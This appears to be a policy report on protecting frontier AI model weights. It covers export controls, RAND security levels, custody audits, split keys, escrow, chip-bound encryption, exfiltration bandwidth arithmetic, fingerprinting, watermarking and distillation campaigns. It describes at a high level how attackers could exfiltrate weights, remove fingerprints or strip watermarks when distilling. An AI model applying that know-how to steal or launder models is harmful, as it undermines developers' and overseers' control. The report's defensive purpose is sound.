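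BIS's own words from 2023 are strong evidence against its current claim that its rule already covered rented computing. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* quotes the agency as worried about Chinese use of rented computing and saying that it "continues to evaluate how it may approach this through a regulatory response." That passage is from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which also contains the rule. The phrase "for an entity" can be read broadly enough to cover renting, but a company that read the whole document had good reason to think that renting was still allowed.

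Congress could settle the question of authority for the future. Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. Kasanmascheff explains that the bill would let Commerce require licences for remote access itself when the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. It had not become law when WilmerHale wrote on 18 November.

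The better-known AI OVERWATCH Act would affect remote access less directly. According to Kasanmascheff, the bill as introduced in the House would give Congress 30 days' notice of certain chip licences for China and the chance to block them by joint resolution. That would add political review before an export but would not reveal who later rents the chip. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January. In July, WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported its inclusion in the Senate's defence bill. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* records that the House passed its own defence bill a week later, by 219 votes to 206. The AI OVERWATCH Act now depends on the same unfinished negotiations as the Chip Security Act, so any provisions on remote access could change or be dropped.

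## Who can hold model weights, and how can their safekeeping be checked?

When a training run on rented chips ends, the chips stay in the data centre, but the developer can send the weights anywhere. Several organisations may then hold a copy for good reasons. An auditor can check whether the developer knows where those copies are, who can read them and how hard it would be to steal one, but this kind of audit cannot prove that no other copies exist.

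### Where the legitimate copies are

A developer accumulates copies of a model's weights long before training ends. If it saves a checkpoint every three hours during a 90-day run, it makes 720 checkpoints, each at least two terabytes for a model with a trillion weights. The developer will probably delete most of them, but it keeps some for research and stores backups in a second location in case of fire or hardware failure.

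The weights of a finished model are copied to more places. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists five environments in which a developer has to protect them: training, research on the trained model, the company's internal use, the public service, and "on-premises deployment", where another organisation runs the model independently. Each group of chips that runs the model for users needs a copy of the weights in its memory, so if one copy occupies 40 chips, a service that uses 20,000 chips has about 500 copies loaded at once.

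A cloud partner may own the machines that hold those 500 copies. Its staff rarely have permission to read the weights, but technicians repair the servers and administrators control the systems that the developer's software runs on. An auditor who counted only authorised readers would miss many people who could help a thief.

Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, can do much of their work by sending the model questions. Some tests require changing the weights or examining the model's internal calculations. The developer can run these tests on its own machines under the evaluator's direction, so the evaluator doesn't need its own copy of the weights.

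Copies can also end up on researchers' computers. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' hardware and laptops, but expected developers to confine them increasingly to data centres. A developer with a copy on a laptop would not meet even the second of RAND's five security levels, which requires weights to be kept only on servers.

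People can misuse a model without holding its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's programming interface. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it through an outside tip in April 2026. Nobody took any weights, so an inventory of files would not have revealed the misuse. An auditor should still count it as a failure of custody, because custody includes control over who can use the model.

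### What a custody audit would examine

The audit would start with a list of every known copy of the weights. For each copy, the list would give the location, version, purpose, owner of the machine, and a hash commitment. The auditor would visit a random sample of the locations and watch the operator recalculate each hash. A hash may not match the list because the developer compressed the model or adapted it for a customer, so the list has to record which file each version came from.

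Searching the company's computers for known hashes will find exact copies, but not copies that have been compressed or cut into pieces. The auditor should also ask about any very large file that nobody can explain. The list of copies can then be checked against the chip auditor's figures. If the operator assigns 20,000 chips to serving the model, enough for 500 copies, and the list shows only 300 loaded copies, either 200 copies are missing from the list or some of the chips are doing something else.

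Access logs allow the auditor to compare how often somebody read the weights with how often somebody needed to. A server normally reads the whole file when it starts, so:

expected reading = number of starts × size of the file

Suppose 500 groups of chips each load a 2 TB file of model weights once in a month. The storage system should have supplied 1,000 TB. If it logged 1,040 TB, the extra 40 TB equals 20 complete copies. Failed start-ups and backups might account for it, and the developer should have records of both. But this comparison misses anyone who copies the weights from the memory of a running server, and it can't be relied on if an intruder can edit the logs. RAND therefore calls for the hardware itself to protect the monitoring logs from its fourth security level upwards.

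An encrypted copy of the weights on a stolen disk is useless without a key, so the auditor would next ask where the keys are, which people and programs can use them, and how quickly the developer can withdraw them. A drill provides better evidence than a written policy. The developer could withdraw the key from a test server and restart the server while the auditor checks that it can no longer load the weights.

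Staff checks are harder to audit because personnel files are private. The auditor can compare the list of accounts with the payroll and the dates of background checks without reading what the checks found. If a random sample of 60 accounts contains none that the developer should have closed, the auditor can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of all accounts have this fault. That would be reassuring for a chip inventory, where a small error means a few missing chips, but it is much less reassuring for weights, because a thief may need only one forgotten account. The auditor should therefore examine every account with access to the weights, which is much easier with 30 accounts than with 3,000.

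The most convincing test is an attempted theft. RAND's fourth security level includes both automated and manual attempts to extract the weights. A developer could put a dummy file of the same size behind the same protections and hire a skilled team to steal it. If the team succeeds, the developer has a weakness to fix, but if it fails, the auditor knows only that the protections withstood a team with less time and money than a foreign intelligence service would have.

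### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale sorts defences by the strongest attacker they are likely to stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making completely untargeted attacks | Access controls and logs, basic encryption of the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate-effort or untargeted attacks | Weights only on servers, keys in a management system, monitoring of copies |
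| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying difficult, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, computation in protected hardware, four independent layers |
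| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, no spare route to a lost key, eight independent layers |

RAND based the levels on 38 methods of attack and interviews with about 30 experts. The methods range from stolen passwords and bribery to armed break-ins. A strong defence against one does not make up for a weak defence against another. For example, a thief can steal the weights from a poorly protected backup even if the developer guards its main store well.

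The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Their views on the top two levels ranged from believing that SL3 measures are enough against any attacker to believing that no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the developer reduced that number to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or impractical.

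These disagreements make the scale hard to use as a pass mark. RAND says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. An auditor can report fairly objectively which SL3 measures a company has in place, but deciding whether the company *is* at SL3 also requires a judgement about what attackers can do, and two competent auditors could disagree about that.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly asks developers to specify which attackers their security should stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, which is roughly the range of SL3. The code also recommends an internal register of the devices and locations that store unreleased weights, so a signatory should already have the list that a custody auditor would ask for first.

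### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter and notes that Reuters could not verify it. Newmoney's *Financial Times* says the rating describes how well the companies could resist an attack and is not a finding that anyone has stolen a model.

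In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta quotes a harsher verdict from Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security. She said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Rosen is also research director at IAPS, which produced the reports on chip location.

This is weak as an audit result because the press accounts do not explain who carried out the assessments, what evidence they used or which SL3 measures were missing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is better evidence. According to Gupta, Anthropic acknowledged in the report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers using advanced methods. A company has little reason to understate its own security, so this admission is more persuasive than an anonymous rating. Anthropic also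 said it did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level. That claim is more convenient for Anthropic, and the company can't inspect its rivals' systems to check it.

Anthropic told the newspaper that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that companies and governments needed to keep working together on the problem. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* reports OpenAI's reply that model security is one of its main priorities and that it has many layers of protection, some of which use AI. Neither company disputed the rating in its reported reply.

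OpenAI had tightened its security well before this. Babel's *FT*, a summary of an earlier Financial Times report, describes fingerprint scanners on some rooms, isolated computers for much of the company's technology, and a rule that nothing may connect to the internet without specific approval. People at the company gave the newspaper this account. An outside auditor would want to test whether the internet rule also covers the servers of OpenAI's cloud partners, which fingerprint scanners in San Francisco do not protect.

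Rosen said better protection would require isolated systems, tighter control of suppliers and fewer employees with access, all of which could slow the development of new models. A company that did this alone would fall behind its competitors. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, argued that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more." A requirement would reduce this disadvantage, since every developer subject to it would face the same delay.

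Rosen also wants the government to give companies classified assessments of the threats they face. An auditor would need these too. Without knowing what foreign intelligence services can do, a private auditor could check whether a company had taken the listed SL4 measures but would find it hard to judge whether they were strong enough.

Outsiders already get a limited view of some company documents. In its sabotage risk report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said that some external reviewers would receive the passages it had removed from the public version and comment on whether the removals were justified. This is a useful check on secrecy, but a custody auditor would also have to test the controls that the document describes.

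### The draft standard for SL5

The most detailed plan for SL5, the top security level, is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (March 2026). They belong to a non-profit task force that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years, up to $1 billion and the support of a state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, so the draft concentrates on buildings, chips and staff programmes that take years to prepare.

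The task force's central idea is the "weight enclave", a group of machines in a single building that contains the weights and as little else as possible. Only software that the developer has tested and signed may run there, and nobody may write code interactively. The enclave sits inside a larger research network, which has no connection to the internet. A model protected this way could serve the company's own researchers but not the public online. The task force's main example is a company whose models do most of its AI research, because such a company might earn more from using a model internally than from selling access to it.

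The draft sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher level. Only people at the top level may enter the secure area unescorted, and there must always be two of them. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are good enough for this threat and leave open whether the government would have to help.

The draft adapts American rules for buildings that hold classified information. Its weakest part for independent auditing is a short line on accreditation, which has the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approve the building. The draft's acknowledged contributors also include security executives from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their involvement probably makes the requirements more realistic, but a developer that helps write the standard and then approves its own building is assessing itself.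 An outside auditor could apply the same requirements and approve the building instead.

The standard covers more than weights, because thieves who learn how a developer trains its models may be able to build a model of their own. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that someone can pass on part of it in a brief conversation. An inventory of weight files would not reveal such a leak.

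### How long would it take to send the weights out?

Weight files are large, and text is small. A developer can therefore limit the speed at which data leave the enclave so that answers get out but a stolen model takes too long. The time needed is:

time = size of the file in bits / outgoing bits per second

One terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits. Sending it out takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, at 1 Gbit/s, a common speed for an office connection. At 1 Mbit/s it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights fills 2 TB, so it takes twice as long. A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first. Reducing each weight to 4 bits would cut the file to 0.5 TB and the time at 1 Mbit/s to 46 days, though it usually lowers the model's quality somewhat.

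If a transfer takes 93 days and guards discover the intruder after a week, they can stop it with most of the file still inside. But RAND reports that most advanced intruders stay in a system for years before anyone finds them. In two years, a 1 Mbit/s connection could carry almost 8 TB, enough for several models. To make a 2 TB file take ten years, the developer would have to reduce the limit to about 51 kbit/s, roughly the speed of a 1990s dial-up modem. In practice, the theft would take longer because the thief would have to share the connection with legitimate traffic.

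A limit of 51 kbit/s would be enough for a small research team. A fragment of text takes about 32 bits without compression, so the connection could carry around 1,600 fragments per second. A public service sending 50 fragments per second to each of 100,000 users would need 160 Mbit/s for the answers alone, which is fast enough to copy out a 1 TB file in about 14 hours. This difference explains much of the "heated debate" among RAND's experts, some of whom thought output limits extremely useful and practical, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Both views can be correct, depending on how the model is used.

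Thiergart and colleagues would build the limit on outgoing data into hardware, so that an attacker who had taken over the software could not raise it. They accept that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the data that legitimately need to leave. To reduce those data, the enclave could send only final answers and discard the model's long working notes. The limit would also slow the developer's own transfers. Two enclaves could not have a direct network connection, so employees would have to carry large files between them on encrypted disks, and a training run divided among several sites might become impractical.

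An auditor can test the limit by trying to send out a large dummy file, but must first find every route out of the network. The limits for all the copies have to be added together, because an intruder could take a different part of the file from each. If ten sites each hold a copy of a one-terabyte file and allow 1 Mbit/s, an intruder with access to all ten could have the whole file in about nine days. A network limit does not stop someone from walking out with a disk, so the auditor also has to check doors, searches and the destruction of old drives.

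### Custody that needs more than one party

Two-person approval is the simplest way to prevent a single employee from releasing the weights. One person requests the action and another must approve it before the system carries it out. RAND includes approval by several people at SL3, and the SL5 draft requires it for critical operations on the weights. Either person can block the action, and work stops if one of them is ill or asleep. Organisations have long used such controls. The American security standard on which the SL5 draft builds already includes them and recommends rotating the pairs to make collusion harder.

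If both people work for the developer, a senior manager may be able to pressure both. An approver from another organisation would be harder to pressure, but would have to be available whenever the developer needed a decision. Approvers also need an accurate description of the request. If an attacker controls the screen, someone who thinks they are approving a backup may be approving the theft of the weights.

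#### Splitting the key

Cryptography can enforce shared approval without relying on an approval program. The developer encrypts the weights and divides the key into n shares, any k of which can rebuild it. The standard method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, encodes the key in a curve and makes each share a point on it. Any k of these points determine the curve, just as two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola.

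In a 3-of-5 scheme, the key S is the starting value of a random parabola, and each holder receives one point on it:

f(x) = S + ax + bx²

In a toy example with S = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 31, the five shares f(1) to f(5) are 15, 2, 30, 6 and 23. The first three holders can recover the key by calculating 3 × 15 − 3 × 2 + 30 = 69, which leaves a remainder of 7. Any other three can do the same with different multipliers. Two holders alone learn nothing about the key, because for every possible key a parabola passes through both their points. A real key is a number with dozens of digits.

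The scheme tolerates some stolen shares and some absent holders. If each share independently has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief gets at least three is about 0.12 per cent. If each holder has a 90 per cent chance of answering within an hour, at least three will answer 99 per cent of the time. All five would answer only 59 per cent of the time, so requiring all of them would often delay the developer.

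No single share of a 3-of-5 key carries a veto, because blocking a request requires withholding three shares. The distribution of shares therefore matters as much as the mathematics. Suppose the developer holds two shares and its cloud provider, a regulator and a neutral trustee hold one each. The developer can rebuild the key with any one of the others. But the three outsiders can also rebuild it without the developer, and the cloud provider already stores the encrypted file. To stop them from decrypting the weights on their own, the developer can encrypt the weights a second time with its own key, which gives it a veto.

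The custody auditor should not be one of the five, because a body that approves each use of the weights helps run the operation it would later audit.

Split keys are already in use. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, requires at least three of seven trusted outsiders to take part before it uses its most important signing key. Sharing control of a frontier model's weights among independent organisations is still only a proposal, and it is harder because ICANN uses its key at ceremonies held a few times a year, while a model runs all day. If the 500 loaded copies described earlier each restart once a month, the key holders would receive about 17 requests a day and would probably end up approving them automatically.

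#### Escrow with a neutral body

In escrow, a third party keeps something and releases it only under agreed conditions. Software companies have long deposited their source code this way, so that customers can maintain a program if its supplier goes bankrupt. For model weights, the neutral body could hold either a spare copy or a key, and the two options would have very different results.

A body that holds only a spare copy of the weights can't veto the model's use, because the developer can still run its own copies. The spare is useful if the developer loses its files, or if investigators later need to examine the exact model that caused an accident. Storing it doesn't slow the service, but it gives thieves another target. The body can hold the encrypted file without its key and use a hash to show that nobody has altered it. Someone has to decrypt the file and run it to confirm that it contains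 a working model, preferably in a sealed room where neither side can take it away.

A body that holds a key the model can't run without can block every new use of the model. If that body's office burns down or a court freezes its assets, the developer may be unable to restart its service. A spare key reduces this danger, but the developer must guard it too. RAND's SL5 rules out alternative ways of retrieving a key, which is hard to reconcile with escrow for emergencies. The developer has to weigh the risk of losing the weights against the risk of someone else getting them.

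#### Weights that run only on approved chips

Encryption can also restrict where a model runs. The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* proposes doing this with a sealed secure processor beside each AI chip, like the one suggested for monitoring training. Instructions would have to pass through this processor before the chip could run them. The developer would encrypt the weights so that only specified devices could decrypt and use them.

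The secure processor could also enforce rules that several parties had agreed on, and updates to those rules would need several parties' digital signatures. If every signatory had to approve an update, any one of them could block it. A rule might also require a valid licence for large computations. Whoever renewed the licences could then stop a model, and perhaps every model on the same kind of device, by letting a licence expire.

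To prevent owners from removing the controls, sensors would permanently disable the chip if they detected an attempt to open the case. The memo suggests nanothermite, a material that burns at very high temperatures, and a circuit that would set it off if the device lost all power. A false alarm or a flat battery could therefore destroy an expensive chip. If all the approved devices failed together, the developer would also lose the model, so it would need to keep a second approved set elsewhere.

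The flexHEG memo goes too far in claiming that on-chip checks would remove the need for central chip registries, location tracking and even inspections, because it leaves the security of the assembly chain out of its scope. Someone would still have to check that an approved device was genuine and that nobody had altered it in the factory. The encryption also would not stop a developer that had kept an unencrypted copy of the weights from running it on ordinary chips. To prevent this, the developer would have to train the model on approved devices and never let the weights leave them unencrypted.

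The memo's target was to demonstrate convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, but Ansari still classed such processors as research in April 2026. The arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Who can block a use of the weights | Cost in speed and availability | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | Either person | Both must be available | Established practice inside organisations |
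| 3-of-5 split key | Any three holders together | Delay at each decryption; two holders can be absent | Established for other keys, a proposal for shared control of frontier weights |
| Escrow of a spare copy | Nobody | None for the running service, but one more copy to guard | Established for source code, a proposal for frontier weights |
| Escrow of an indispensable key | The neutral body | Restarts depend on one outside organisation | Proposal |
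| Weights tied to approved chips | Whoever approves devices or renews licences | New hardware; false alarms may destroy chips | Research |

### Decrypted weights in chip memory

Splitting a key protects stored weights, but a chip can't do ordinary calculations on them while they're encrypted. Once three holders have rebuilt the key, a server decrypts the weights and keeps them in its chips' memory for as long as it runs. An intruder who controls that server can copy the weights without the holders' approval. The holders can refuse to rebuild the key at the next restart, which eventually stops the developer's service but doesn't affect the stolen copy.

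Protected hardware can narrow this gap. The holders could release the key to a chip only after attestation showed that the chip was genuine and running approved software. The weights would reach the chip encrypted, and only the chip would decrypt them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that computing in protected hardware was a strategic next step towards better security for weights, though it was not then ready for everyday use.

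Current chips still fall short of what the SL5 draft requires. Thiergart and colleagues explain that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection and code checking depend on a secure area in the server's main processor, so the AI chip has no defense of its own if that processor is compromised. Commercial designs also aren't meant to stop someone with physical access to the chip. And an attacker might be able to send the weights out by combining approved operations that are each harmless alone.

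The draft's proposals include sealed chips that detect tampering and may erase their secrets, encrypted connections between chips, and a limit on outgoing data in case the other protections fail. Developers would need chipmakers to build some of these features into future designs, which takes years. Until then, an auditor who finds that five reliable organisations share the key has checked the protection of only the stored copies. Protection of the 500 copies in memory depends on the security of the servers, the people who can touch them and the cables that lead out of the building.

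## What does accountability rest on once weights have been copied?

Nuclear inspectors look for missing uranium and plutonium by balancing the books of each plant:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

The chip ledger works the same way. Suppose an operator starts the year with 10,000, receives 2,000, sells 500 and has 11,450 at the end:

10,000 + 2,000 − 500 − 11,450 = 50

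A finding that fifty chips are missing is clearer than the result of a plutonium audit usually is. Plants handle plutonium as powders and liquids, so measurement errors leave a small difference between the recorded and measured amounts even when nobody has taken any.

For weights, suppose a developer starts the month with 300 registered copies of a model, makes 40 more and deletes 25, and the auditor finds 315:

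300 + 40 − 25 − 315 = 0

If an intruder copied one of those files during the month, the balance would still be zero, because the original stayed where it was. The equation works for plutonium because a kilogram of it can't be in two places at once, which isn't true of a file. The comparison of access logs described earlier comes closer to detecting a theft, since it measures copying instead of counting files.

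An inventory of weights is still useful because it can reveal that a disk has disappeared, that somebody has altered a registered file, or that the developer has forgotten about a copy. It also gives investigators a list of the people and companies who could have leaked the model. But it can't show that no other copy exists. Even if the police recover a stolen disk, the developer may not regain control of the model, because the thief may already have copied it.

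The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives as one reason for strict licensing that, after even one diversion of model weights, "it would be difficult to prevent further dissemination across the world." A small failure rate therefore matters much more for weights than for chips. If an operator loses 1 per cent of its chips every year, it still has 95 per cent after five years. If 20 organisations hold a model and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in any year, the chance of at least one leak within five years is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

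### Four routes out of custody

Once a model is outside its developer's control, an investigator has to work out where it came from. The evidence depends on how it left:

| Route | What the new holder gets | Evidence of origin that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or leak | The developer's file | A matching hash, until somebody changes the file; access logs; marks hidden in the model |
| Deliberate open release | The published file | The publisher's announcement, signature and hash |
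| Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) | A changed version of the file | Similarity between the two sets of weights; some hidden marks |
| Distillation | Answers from the model, used to train another, called the student | The provider's account records; the student's training data; sometimes traces in the student's writing |

The best-known leaks came from people who had been given access. In February 2023, Meta offered its first Llama models to researchers who applied, and about a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. In January 2024, a model of unknown origin called Miqu appeared online. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

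Mistral made Miqu by retraining Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, and gave the customer a compressed version, so a hash of Llama 2 would not have matched the leaked file. Mensch also said that the leaked version carried a watermark, a hidden mark of its origin.

These cases don't show how common theft is. People who post a model on a public forum want others to find it, while an intelligence service that had stolen one would keep quiet.

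### Recognising a changed copy

Changing one weight from 0.1250 to 0.1251 alters about half the bits of a model file's hash. The hash therefore can't show how much a file has changed, and a thief can alter one number in seconds so that the stolen copy's hash no longer matches the original's.

An investigator who has both files can compare the weights directly. If a and b are the two lists of weights, one common measure is:

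similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies each weight in one list by the corresponding weight in the other and adds up the products. The bottom adjusts for the overall size of the weights. Identical files score 1, and a lightly fine-tuned model usually scores close to 1 against its parent. Two unrelated lists of n random numbers centred on zero typically score within about 1/√n of zero. For a billion weights that is about 0.00003, so even a score of 0.1 would be far too high to be a coincidence.

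Real weights are not quite random, though, so the investigator also needs to know how similar unrelated models are. A thief can make the comparison harder by rearranging the model's internal units, which changes the order of the weights without changing the model's answers. The investigator then has to undo the rearrangement or compare properties that it doesn't affect.

Such comparisons can be hard to interpret. In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI compared how widely the weights were spread in successive layers of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. It reported a correlation of 0.927 and concluded that Huawei had built its model from Alibaba's, which Huawei denied. The correlation was between summaries of the layers, which can look alike in models with similar designs, so it was much weaker evidence than a match between the weights themselves.

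#### Secret questions

Comparing weights is impossible if the suspected thief keeps the file on a private server and sells only the answers. To prepare for this, a developer can train its model to give specific odd answers to certain odd questions, and keep the list secret. Researchers call these pairs fingerprints, although they work differently from a hash. Anyone who has the list and can send questions to the suspect model can test for them.

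Suppose an unrelated model would give the planted answer to any one question with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the investigator asks ten questions and the suspect gives five planted answers, the probability of this happening by chance is about:

252 × (1/1,000)^5 ≈ 2.5 × 10^-13

There are 252 ways to choose which five questions match. The calculation assumes that the questions are independent and that the developer chose them in advance. A developer that chose them afterwards could search for strange answers that the suspect model already gives and claim to have planted them. The developer should therefore deposit a hash commitment of the list with a neutral body before distributing the model.

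Asking a question also reveals it to the suspect, who can then block it, so a developer needs many questions. In 2025, Anshul Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 fingerprints in Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model without reducing its usefulness, and the fingerprints remained after ordinary fine-tuning. With that many, a developer could plant a separate set of 100 private questions in each of 245 recipients' copies. The developer could then tell which recipient had leaked a copy, although several recipients might combine their copies to hide the source.

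Ordinary fine-tuning is a mild test of a fingerprint, because the person doing it is not trying to remove the fingerprint. Later in 2025, Nasery and other colleagues designed attacks that a host could use to avoid identification. The attacks completely defeated ten recent fingerprinting methods while keeping the models useful. A match is still strong evidence of copying, but the lack of one proves very little, especially if the suspect had the time and skill to prepare.

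### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns from answers that the teacher model's provider sent to an apparently ordinary customer. No file leaves the developer, so none of the methods for comparing files applies directly. The student has its own weights and may have a different design from its teacher.

In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these companies had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with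 the Chinese government's knowledge.

The campaigns targeted the most valuable abilities. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that Moonshot used American models to make its Kimi models better at software engineering and mathematics. By mid-2026, Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to teach its own models to reason step by step.

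Billions of tokens is little text by the standards of AI training. Five billion would be about 0.03 per cent of the 15.6 trillion that Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. The agencies nonetheless call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. Both can be true because a developer can train a model in general language on the public web and use a much smaller set of worked solutions to improve its reasoning. But the low volume shows that distillation copies only some of a model's abilities and leaves the developer with most of the training to do.

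The low volume of data also makes distillation hard to stop by limiting network bandwidth. At 32 bits per token, five billion tokens take up 20 GB, a hundredth of the size of a 2 TB weight file. At 51 kbit/s, stealing that file would take ten years, but copying the tokens would take only 36 days.

#### Finding the customer

Most of the evidence of distillation is in providers' account records. The agencies recommend looking for accounts that run day and night without the breaks a person would take, new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum, and groups of accounts that behave alike. These signs can be faint. If a campaign spreads five billion tokens a month across 1,000 accounts, each averages about 170,000 tokens a day, as a busy programmer's might.

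The companies allegedly spread their requests across several providers and cloud services, and switched automatically when one blocked them. They also used unofficial resellers known as "transfer stations" to hide where the requests came from. A single provider would see only part of the campaign, so the agencies want providers to share intelligence, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*, which dates the advisory to 8 September. An auditor trusted by several providers could match some of this activity across their records without showing any provider its rivals' customer lists.

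Another recommendation could mislead auditors. Help Net Security reports that providers may send suspected distillers to weaker models, or alter their answers, without telling them. An independent evaluator who sends thousands of systematic questions from an ordinary account could look much like a distiller. The evaluator might test a weaker model than the public uses and publish the wrong result. To avoid this, evaluators would need registered accounts or a signed statement of which model answered.

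#### Traces in the student

A watermark in the teacher's writing can leave evidence inside the student. In one common method, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into a "green" half and a "red" half, and the division changes from token to token. The model slightly favours green. If a text has T tokens, of which G are green, the investigator calculates:

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

The watermark makes a model favour certain "green" tokens. Ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 of them, which gives a z-score near zero. A text with 130 is 30 above the expected count, and with a standard deviation of 7.07 its z-score is about 4.2, which would happen by chance roughly once in 90,000 texts. Readers would not notice the bias, but a student model can pick it up from its training data. Researchers at Meta reported in 2024 that they could detect the bias in a student with high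 confidence even when only 5 per cent of its training text was watermarked.

In 2025, Leyi Pan and colleagues tested whether a student model could learn from a watermarked teacher model without inheriting the watermark. They succeeded both by paraphrasing the training text and by cancelling the watermark's bias as the trained student generated answers. The second method kept nearly all of what the student had learned and took little extra computing. A watermark is therefore useful for catching a developer that didn't expect one, but an organised campaign could remove it.

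The student's training transcript would be better evidence. If the student model's developer had to submit to an independent training audit, the auditor could find the teacher's answers in the data. But paraphrased answers might be hard to recognise, and a developer hiding distillation would have a strong reason to stay outside the scheme. The auditor would also need to know which uses of a teacher's answers were permitted, since the three agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique in itself.

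Compute accounting could miss distillation entirely. The agencies dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation. An accurate count of a student model's chip-hours can likewise omit the computing used to train its teacher.

### The export control on weights

The United States briefly had an export control specifically for model weights, which BIS introduced in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS chose training compute as a stand-in for ability because no better measure was available.

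BIS would normally have refused permission to send such weights anywhere except 18 partner countries and territories. Companies based in the United States or one of those partners could also have kept weights elsewhere if they met certain security requirements, but not in Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covered models that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology. Compressing or fine-tuning one of these models would not have exempted it.

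The rule exempted open weights and any closed model less capable than the best open one. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a model that was worse than one they could download. The threshold would therefore rise whenever somebody published a stronger open model, without any decision by BIS.

Users could also fine-tune an open model, up to an allowance, without bringing it under the control. The explanation published with the rule set the allowance at 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the compute needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. If matching that model took 10^26 operations, a company could add 2.5 × 10^25, about two-thirds of the compute for Meta's Llama 3.1 run.

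The control took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped it before that date, according to Mondaq, but took another 18 months to repeal it formally. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded it on 19 November 2026 and stated that it had "never been enforced." Holland & Knight confirm that the repeal removed entry 4E091, which covered weights, and the provision on models trained abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also lists the entry as deleted.

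Nobody can therefore say from experience whether the control would have worked. It could have made companies think carefully before putting weights in a foreign data centre, and its security conditions might have prevented some thefts. But thieves would have ignored the licence requirement, and the rule placed no new restrictions on access to models through programming interfaces, which is the kind of access the companies accused of distillation used.

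### Acting before there is anything to copy

If nobody can recall a copied model, it makes sense to put the most demanding checks before the first outside copy. A developer could test a model for dangerous abilities during training and again before sending it to cloud partners. If the tests found such abilities, the developer could keep the weights in one well-protected building or delete them. The auditor would then examine the decision to distribute the model before it was carried out.

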